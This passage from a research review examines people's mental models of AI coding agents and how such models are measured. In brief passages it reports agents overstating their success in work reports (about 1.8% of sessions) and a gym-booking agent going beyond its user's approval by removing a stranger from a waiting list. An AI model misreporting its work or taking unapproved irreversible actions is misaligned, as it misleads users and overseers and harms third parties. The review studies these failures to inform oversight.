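Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the students who had used the chatbot did better at adding features. In both groups, more experienced students did better on the questions, but novices with the agent built first versions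 as accurate as those of experts with the agent, so one could tell little from a good first version about whether the student understood it.

The students answered most of the questions without their code in front of them, whereas a working programmer can look things up. The agent group did worse on every type of question except how the website would change after an edit, which is the closest of the four types to predicting behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that students remember less about code they did not write, but weaker evidence that they cannot work out what it will do.

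Students who pasted in the task description as a prompt or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. These habits may prevent learning, or students who are less interested in the code may be more likely to adopt them. Either way, giving users a button to approve changes does not ensure that they read them.

### When the user has the wrong model of the task

The user can also be wrong about the task, and a good assistant should notice this. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a programmer whose program stops because it cannot find a package. She assumes the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. She already has the package, but reinstalling it does nothing because the program is running in a different Python environment, which has its own packages. An agent that works out why she made the request can check which environment is active and switch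 to the right one.

This resembles inverse planning with the roles reversed, since the agent now has to infer the person's belief. Ruan and colleagues write the inference as

P(belief | what she saw, request, conversation) ∝ P(conversation | what she saw, request, belief) × P(belief | what she saw, request)

The last factor is how plausible the belief was given only the error message and the request. The factor before it is how well the belief explains what she has said and done since.

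Software experts examined 100 longer sessions from SWE-chat to see how often agents do this in real work. In 53, the user's instruction was complete and correct. In the other 47, it left out something necessary, contained a mistake, or both, so following it literally would not have been enough.

| What the agent did | Sessions | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
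| Asked a question but kept the user's mistaken view of the problem | 16 | 34.0% |
| Noticed the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

The 19.1% rate is low, but it comes from only nine sessions. If the 47 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 10% to 33%. The figure also isn't specific to false beliefs, because 24 of the 47 instructions were merely incomplete. In five cases, the experts did not think the gap came from the user's beliefs or preferences.

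BASIS itself is a separate test of 390 invented cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences, each built around a user's mistaken belief. The researchers asked six models for a solution directly, then asked them to infer the user's belief and background and use these in the solution. They also tried the second method with ten turns of earlier conversation. The main judge was Qwen3.8-27B, itself one of the six models, which scored the solutions against a checklist. These are the scores out of 100 for four of the models on the software cases:

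| Model | Asked directly | Told to infer the user's belief | The same, with earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 39 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 28 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49 | 53 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21 | 28 | 60 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 when asked only what the user believed and 24 when asked only to solve the problem. The two checklists may differ in difficulty, but the pattern resembles the inert knowledge that Sarter and Woods found in some pilots. Telling the model to consider the user's belief raised the second score to 39, while telling it to think step by step raised it only to 28.

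Part of that benefit may come from the hint. Every case in the test contains a mistaken belief, so a model scores well by treating the user as mistaken each time. In real sessions, where about half the instructions were fine, such a model would waste people's time by questioning correct requests. The large gain from the earlier conversation is also hard to interpret because the conversation can contain clues about the fault as well as about the user.

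Ruan and colleagues want agents to depart from an instruction when it won't achieve the user's goal, but the gym agent caused trouble by going beyond what its user had approved. A programmer would probably welcome a switch to another Python environment because it is easy to reverse and affects nobody else, whereas removing a stranger from a waiting list is hard to reverse and affects the stranger. Even when a correction is welcome, the agent should explain it. If it switches environments and replies only that the program now works, the programmer will go on thinking that reinstalling the package fixed it, and will ask for a reinstall next time.

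### The agent's report as evidence

Someone who delegates an hour of work to a coding agent mostly has to rely on its report to revise her model of it, whereas an employee can watch a delivery robot drive down the long corridor. The more often the agent mentions problems when it has them, the more she should learn from a report that mentions none.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent can finish a task without hitting an obstacle, and that it always reports no obstacles when it hits none. If it mentions 90% of the obstacles it hits, a clean report should raise her confidence that it hit none to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10), or about 96%. If it mentions only half of them, her confidence should rise to about 82%. If it never mentions any, a clean report is uninformative and her confidence should stay at 70%.

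An update can also make an agent mention obstacles less often. A user who has learned to trust the agent's work when it reports no obstacles will then be too confident in the new version, much like the players whose partner Marvin began making different errors.

Agents can also overstate their success when they report on their work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found this in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, or about one in 55. A user could work with an agent for weeks without seeing it happen and forget the warning, as drivers forget the limits of cruise control that they never encounter. When it does happen, she may not notice, because the report will look like all the others.

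An agent's action records are better evidence than its summary because they show which files it opened and which commands it ran. Reading them could have corrected the belief about .gitignore, while reading a summary that said the database now works would not have. But with an average of nine actions per request, most people will read only a few of the records.

Even a complete report comes too late if the agent has already done something it cannot undo, as in the gym example. ASD recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those involving other people or outside services, and that individuals use agents only for low-risk tasks. Petridis and colleagues propose rough drafts, complete test runs and check-ins when the agent encounters an ambiguity. A test run that listed "cancel another customer's place" among its steps would have shown the man that his mental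 model of the agent was wrong in time for him to stop it.

### Can users predict the next action?

None of these studies measured whether users can predict what an agent will do next. Brachman's and Naik's participants described how they thought their systems worked, and Petridis's participants wrote briefs that no agent carried out. The SWE-chat records show how users reacted but not what they had expected. Balepur and colleagues tested students' knowledge of the code, and Ruan and colleagues tested agents' knowledge of users. The Indian Express describes a larger set of records, hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025. These records show that people delegated mundane tasks such as editing documents and searching for products, but not why they were comfortable doing so.

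Researchers could measure how well programmers predict an agent's actions by stopping a recorded session just before an action, asking a programmer what the agent will do, and then showing her what it did, as Anderson and colleagues did with the tank. They would need to choose the moments carefully. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, so someone who always predicted that it wouldn't ask would be right about 97% of the time without understanding when it does.

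The programmer could get most of these predictions right and still believe that .gitignore keeps her passwords private, if the recordings never showed the agent opening a file containing them. So researchers would also have to ask her directly which files the agent can read, which accounts it can use and what it can do to other people's data.

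## How mental models are measured and what each measure misses

Asking people about their mental models can create or change the beliefs a study is meant to measure. If a researcher asks a programmer which files her coding agent can read, and she has never thought about it, she will probably work out an answer on the spot. The researcher will then record a belief she did not hold before the question. She may also check the agent's settings afterward and change her mental model as a result.

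Something similar happened to Bill, who discovered the feedback theory of the thermostat while Kempton was interviewing him. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, suspected that this problem is unavoidable. They compared it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which implies that nobody can measure both the position and the momentum of a particle perfectly. The more thoroughly a researcher examines someone's current mental model, the more she interferes with what it will become.

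Rouse and Morris called this a conjecture and did not estimate the size of the effect. They concluded that researchers should stop looking for a person's "true" model and instead look for an account that helps with design and training. Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, called the art of inferring mental models "still very primitive" and noted that some people might say it can't be done, but he thought it would become more important as machines took over physical work and left people to supervise.

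Researchers can at least check how much their questions affect participants' final answers by questioning one group throughout a study and another only at the end. Any difference between the groups' final answers shows the effect of the earlier questions.

### Interviews and thinking aloud

According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers usually study people's mental models of computer systems through structured interviews or think-aloud studies, in which participants say what they are thinking during a task such as searching the web. In a structured interview, everyone answers the same questions in the same order, which makes the answers easier to count and compare, but a looser interview lets the researcher follow up on anything unexpected. After a think-aloud study, the researcher transcribes the recording and marks which ideas appear in it, which can take a long time.

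All these methods assume that people can put their models into words. Rouse and Morris cite a study in which air traffic controllers had difficulty describing their "picture" of the traffic, and another in which people could predict the next value in a series but struggled to explain how. If someone thinks in images, putting those images into words may distort them. Rouse and Morris considered verbal reports more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

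People may also describe what they think they ought to do. In process control research by Rouse and colleagues, what operators said they would do differed from what they did.

Andrews and colleagues point out in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* that researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, which also limits what interviews can reveal. Some air traffic controllers, for example, thought about the distances between aircraft rather than the position of each one. An interviewer who asked only about positions could have got correct answers and missed how the controllers organised their knowledge. The wording of a question can also influence what people think. Andrews and colleagues warn that asking someone how trustworthy an AI system is may make them more sceptical of it.

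### Explaining the system to someone else

In a teach-back task, the participant explains the system in her own words, as if to a newcomer. Researchers can score her explanation by breaking it into separate statements and comparing them with an expert's. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by breaking a short expert account of cruise control into six statements, including that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft and that the control unit calculates the car's speed.

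Suppose the expert's account contains six statements and a driver makes five, three of which are in that account. Her explanation is 50% complete. Her other two statements might be true facts that the expert left out or false beliefs, such as that cruise control stops for red lights. She scores 50% either way, so the researcher also needs to record how many of her statements are false. Counting statements also gives them equal weight, although a driver can safely know nothing about the magnet but needs to know how to turn the system off.

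Explaining something tends to improve people's understanding of it. Hoffman and colleagues note that people often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that having to explain one can correct this. Teach-back is therefore useful for teaching but a poor way to measure someone's mental model before an experiment, because the exercise may improve the model before the experiment begins. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, deliberately combined teaching and measurement by including tutoring methods in their procedure for evaluating explanations of AI.

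Criticising a finished explanation takes less time than producing one. In ShadowBox Lite, the participant reads an explanation, lists what is right and wrong with it, and then compares her list with an expert's. Researchers can also plant mistakes in an explanation and count how many she finds. This tests only for mistakes the researchers thought to plant, and a participant may miss one because she shares the misconception or because she read carelessly.

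### Drawing, sorting and rating

Drawing suits people who can picture a system more easily than they can describe it. Participants usually write down the system's parts and connect them with labelled arrows. Researchers can turn these into statements and score them as they would a spoken explanation. A diagram can show causes and sequences, but it takes time to make.

In a card-sorting task, participants sort cards labeled with concepts into groups that seem to belong together. They can also rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 concepts require 45 ratings and 20 require 190. A procedure called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two concepts only if no chain of other links connects them more closely. The researcher can then compare the participant's network with an expert's by dividing the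 number of links they share by the number that appear in either.

These scores are precise, but they leave out how the concepts are related. One employee may rate "arm" and "short corridor" as closely related because the robot's arm is too wide for the corridor. Another may give the same rating because she thinks the robot uses its arm to open the corridor's door. Both would match the expert on this pair, but they would predict different routes when the arm is out. Hoffman and colleagues warn that card sorting can provide little information about events and processes.

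### Questionnaires and frozen simulations

A comprehension questionnaire is quick to score and lets researchers compare many people, but guessing inflates the results. Someone who knows 40% of the answers on a true-or-false test and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A "don't know" option reduces guessing and distinguishes people who are mistaken from those who are unaware. The questions can still teach people something. A driver who reads "Does the system detect stationary vehicles?" may start to wonder about a limit she had never considered.

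Researchers who study pilots often want to measure situation awareness, which is how well a pilot knows the current facts, understands them and can anticipate what comes next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by Mica Endsley, does this by stopping a simulation without warning and blanking the displays. The pilot then answers questions about such things as the aircraft's altitude or current mode, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's records.

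SAGAT can distinguish the two kinds of mode confusion, but only if the researcher asks both which mode is on and what the aircraft will do next. Suppose a pilot's aircraft is in VNAV ALT, the mode that keeps it at its present altitude past the planned point of descent. If she names the mode correctly but expects the aircraft to descend, she doesn't understand what the mode does. If she thinks a different mode is on, she may have missed the label or forgotten it. Eye tracking alone could not separate these cases in the 747 study.

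Stopping the simulation can also affect the rest of the flight, because a pilot who has just answered a question about modes will probably watch the mode labels more closely. Smith (2000), in *Pilot Situation Awareness of Commercial Aircraft Flight Management Systems*, adapted SAGAT for experienced airline pilots. The automation seemed to take up most of their attention, but Smith tested too few pilots to reach firm conclusions.

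### Choosing what people should predict

A prediction test is the closest measure to what people do when they work with a planner. The participant sees a situation, predicts what the agent will do next, and gets a point if the prediction is right.

Suppose a participant predicts a robot's action in each of ten situations by assuming it will do what she would do. The robot does so in seven of them, so she scores 70%, but she is wrong in all three situations where it acts differently. Her score therefore reflects the researcher's choice of situations rather than any knowledge of the robot. If the researcher had chosen ten situations in which the robot acted as she would in nine, she would have scored 90% with the same mental model.

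The three items the participant got wrong are the most informative, but three are too few to rule out guessing. Someone guessing between two possible actions would get all three wrong one time in eight. With six such items, a guesser would get all six wrong only one time in 64, so a participant who did so would almost certainly have a definite but mistaken model.

Researchers also need to decide which mental models to tell apart. The delivery robot cannot use the short corridor when its arm is out. Suppose Ana thinks the robot always takes the shortest route, and Ben has noticed that it takes the long corridor when it has a parcel but doesn't know about the arm.

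| Situation | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel, arm folded | Short corridor | Short corridor | Short corridor |
| Parcel in its hand, arm out | Short corridor | Long corridor | Long corridor |
| Parcel in a basket, arm folded | Short corridor | Long corridor | Short corridor |
| No parcel, arm stuck out | Short corridor | Short corridor | Long corridor |

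Ana and Ben both get two out of four, so only their individual answers show that they have different models. Ben is right about both of the everyday situations, while Ana is right whenever the arm is folded. If the researcher had used only recordings of ordinary deliveries, Ben would have got full marks. Only the unusual situations, the basket and the stuck arm, show whether someone knows why the robot takes the long corridor.

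Hoffman and colleagues therefore want researchers to give a clear reason for the cases they choose. They also recommend asking participants to explain each prediction, which can reveal when someone is right for the wrong reason, like the woman who predicted the ranking of posts from their length.

### Confidence and near misses

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend asking how confident people are in each prediction. Suppose Carla and Dina both get seven out of ten right. Carla is 95% sure of every answer. Dina is 95% sure of the seven she gets right but only 55% sure of the three she gets wrong. A common way to score such answers is to average

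(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Carla scores 0.27 and Dina 0.09. Someone who was 50% sure of every answer would score 0.25, so Carla would have done slightly better to admit that she had no idea.

Dina and Carla are equally accurate, but they need different help. Dina's model is partial, and she knows roughly where the gaps are, so she will probably check what the robot is doing before she relies on her predictions there. Carla's model is false, and she has no reason to check it.

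An ordinary accuracy score also ignores how close a wrong prediction was. Suppose the tank's estimates in the strategy game are 80 points for attacking one object, 79 for another and 10 for a third, so it attacks the first. Someone who predicted the second has probably understood most of what determines the agent's choice, while someone who predicted the third has not, but both predictions count as wrong. Subtracting the agent's estimate for the predicted attack from its estimate for the actual one shows the difference, with a loss of 1 for the second object and 70 for the third.

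Hamid (2025) used "Loss in Value" to assess in fine detail how 69 people understood an AI agent that explained itself, and to find out which people the explanations failed to help and in which situations. Researchers can calculate this kind of score only when they have the agent's estimate of the value of each possible action. For most coding agents, nobody has a list of possible actions with those values.

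### Inferring the model from behaviour

Researchers can study people's mental models without suggesting ideas to them by observing what they do. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens (1982) in which some people learned about a system by controlling it manually and others by monitoring an automatic controller. When both groups later monitored the system, those who had controlled it did better. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the groups had developed different mental models. The result shows that the training mattered, but it reveals little about what either group's model contained, because performance also depends on how well people read the display and respond to it.

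A more detailed approach is to assume a particular mental model, calculate what someone with that model would do, and adjust the assumptions until the calculation matches people's behaviour. The inverse-planning studies did something similar with people's judgements. A close match shows that the assumed model predicts behaviour well, but other models may match just as well, as a much simpler rule almost did in the first maze experiment. Rouse and Morris complained that researchers too often claimed to have found the real model.

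Rouse and Morris thought that behaviour is a better guide to people's mental models when the task leaves them little choice, and that asking people works better when the task requires deliberate reasoning. Someone steering a vehicle along a narrow path has to adapt to how it handles, so her movements reveal a lot about what she has learned. A thermostat setting reveals less about how someone thinks the thermostat works, because she could have chosen the temperature for many other reasons, such as saving money. By that standard, researchers who study users of coding agents should rely heavily on questions, because these users have a lot of freedom and often reason in words.

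Andrews and colleagues point out that workload, stress and tiredness also affect behaviour. A person who lets an agent continue may expect it to succeed, or may just be too busy to stop it.

Requests for explanations are equally ambiguous. Hoffman and colleagues propose a short checklist that people fill in whenever they ask for one. The reasons they can tick include being surprised by the system, wanting to check their understanding, and wanting to know what it will do next. In the study where people played the search robot's commander, some asked about a route that already looked best on their own map. The checklist could have shown whether they were surprised or just being careful.

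### How well the measures agree

Hoffman and colleagues think that different methods can lead to the same picture of someone's mental model, but they cite two studies in which measures disagreed. St-Cyr and Burns found that people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. Berry and Broadbent found that people could control a simulated industrial process well while having a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. Similarly, in the experiment with the tank, explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent but not their predictions overall.

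Such disagreements can arise even when both measures are sound, because they test different knowledge. A diagram mostly shows what someone knows about how a system works inside, while a prediction test shows what they know about how it behaves. Ben would do well on a test of ordinary deliveries and badly at drawing the robot, and an engineer who had never seen it deliver anything might do the reverse.

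Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method. To save effort, they suggest examining the mental models of 10 to 12 participants in detail. If participants with better models also perform better, later studies could measure only performance. But 12 people are too few to establish this unless the relationship is very strong. If the correlation between model quality and performance were 0.58 in a group of 12, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.87. The relationship could also change with the task, as in the driving studies, where knowledge of cruise control predicted people's reactions in one experiment but not in another.

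Comparing studies is even harder because researchers in different fields use different methods. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) systematically reviewed 88 studies of people's mental models of AI systems. It found that the kind of system and the habits of a research community influenced the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is, especially in research on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. So if studies of drivers and studies of chatbot users reach different conclusions, the difference may come from the methods rather than the people.

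The review also found that the studies had two aims. Some tested how well people understood one system, as Anderson and colleagues did with the tank. Others looked for the everyday theories people hold about a whole class of systems, as Vafa and colleagues did when they asked about language models without naming one. An accuracy score makes more sense for a single system, because researchers can compare people's answers with what it does, whereas a belief about a whole class can be true of one chatbot and false of another.

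Researchers have traditionally asked whether people know how a system behaves or how it works inside. In their review, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found that many studies also assume people understand AI by comparing it to something familiar or by treating it like a person. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may have no separate beliefs about its parts, so if asked to draw them, she could make up a diagram on the spot. The review offers nine guidelines to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make their studies easier to compare. The workshop proposal by Sanchez and colleagues still lists as an open question whether results from different methods can be meaningfully compared.

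### Language models in place of participants

Because studies with people are expensive, some researchers now use a language model instead of participants to read the explanations and make the predictions. The language model can score well by giving its own answers, like the participant who assumed the robot would do what she would do. If a classifier labels 90% of film reviews correctly, a language model that is good at judging reviews can match about 90% of its labels without any information about the classifier.

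In September 2026, Poché and colleagues used an even mix of right and wrong labels, but this did not fully prevent the problem. When the language models saw an explanation, its quality often made little difference. In one test, the classifier had to decide whether a biography belonged to a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. One explanation linked dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another offered only words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the label. The language model averaged 71.2% with either explanation.

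Explanations helped most when labels such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart, so that the language model could not easily solve the task by itself. Explicitly telling the model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing the labels with names such as "Class 1" and "Class 2", so that the language model has to infer what each class means. But an explanation can reveal these meanings. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that gave only the original name of the predicted class, for example by linking "Class 0" to "surgeon". These explanations scored higher than every real method of the same type in the study, although they contained nothing about how the classifier reached its decisions.

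Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that language models ignore explanations. They recommend testing more of the classifier's errors, including the empty explanations as a comparison, and using several language models. Testing more errors is like giving people more of the items on which their model differs from the robot's. Using several language models is a weaker safeguard, because they may all take the same shortcut. Three of the four models in the study agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions.

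Even a well-designed test of this kind measures what a language model can get out of an explanation. A person may overlook the important sentence, misunderstand it or forget it by the next day. In Hong and Roth's January study, a language model often made different predictions than people did, so researchers still need human participants to find out what people learn.

### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

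Someone can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the extent to which people feel they understand, and measure it with a separate questionnaire. Users rate statements about whether the explanation was clear, complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals.

In a test of the questionnaire, eight volunteers used it to rate good and bad explanations of topics such as cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance with so few people. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some mistakes. The volunteers may have marked them down for being sparse, so the test doesn't show whether people would notice a mistake in an otherwise clear and detailed explanation of the kind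 a language model can easily write.

Trust also needs its own measure, because it can fall as people learn more about a system. This happened with the drivers who had read an idealised description of cruise control. A researcher who used trust to measure their understanding would have concluded that they were learning nothing.

A trust rating is also hard to interpret without knowing what the person trusts the system to do. A programmer might rate her trust in a coding agent nine out of ten because it nearly always repairs her database connections. She may still wrongly believe that it can't read her passwords.
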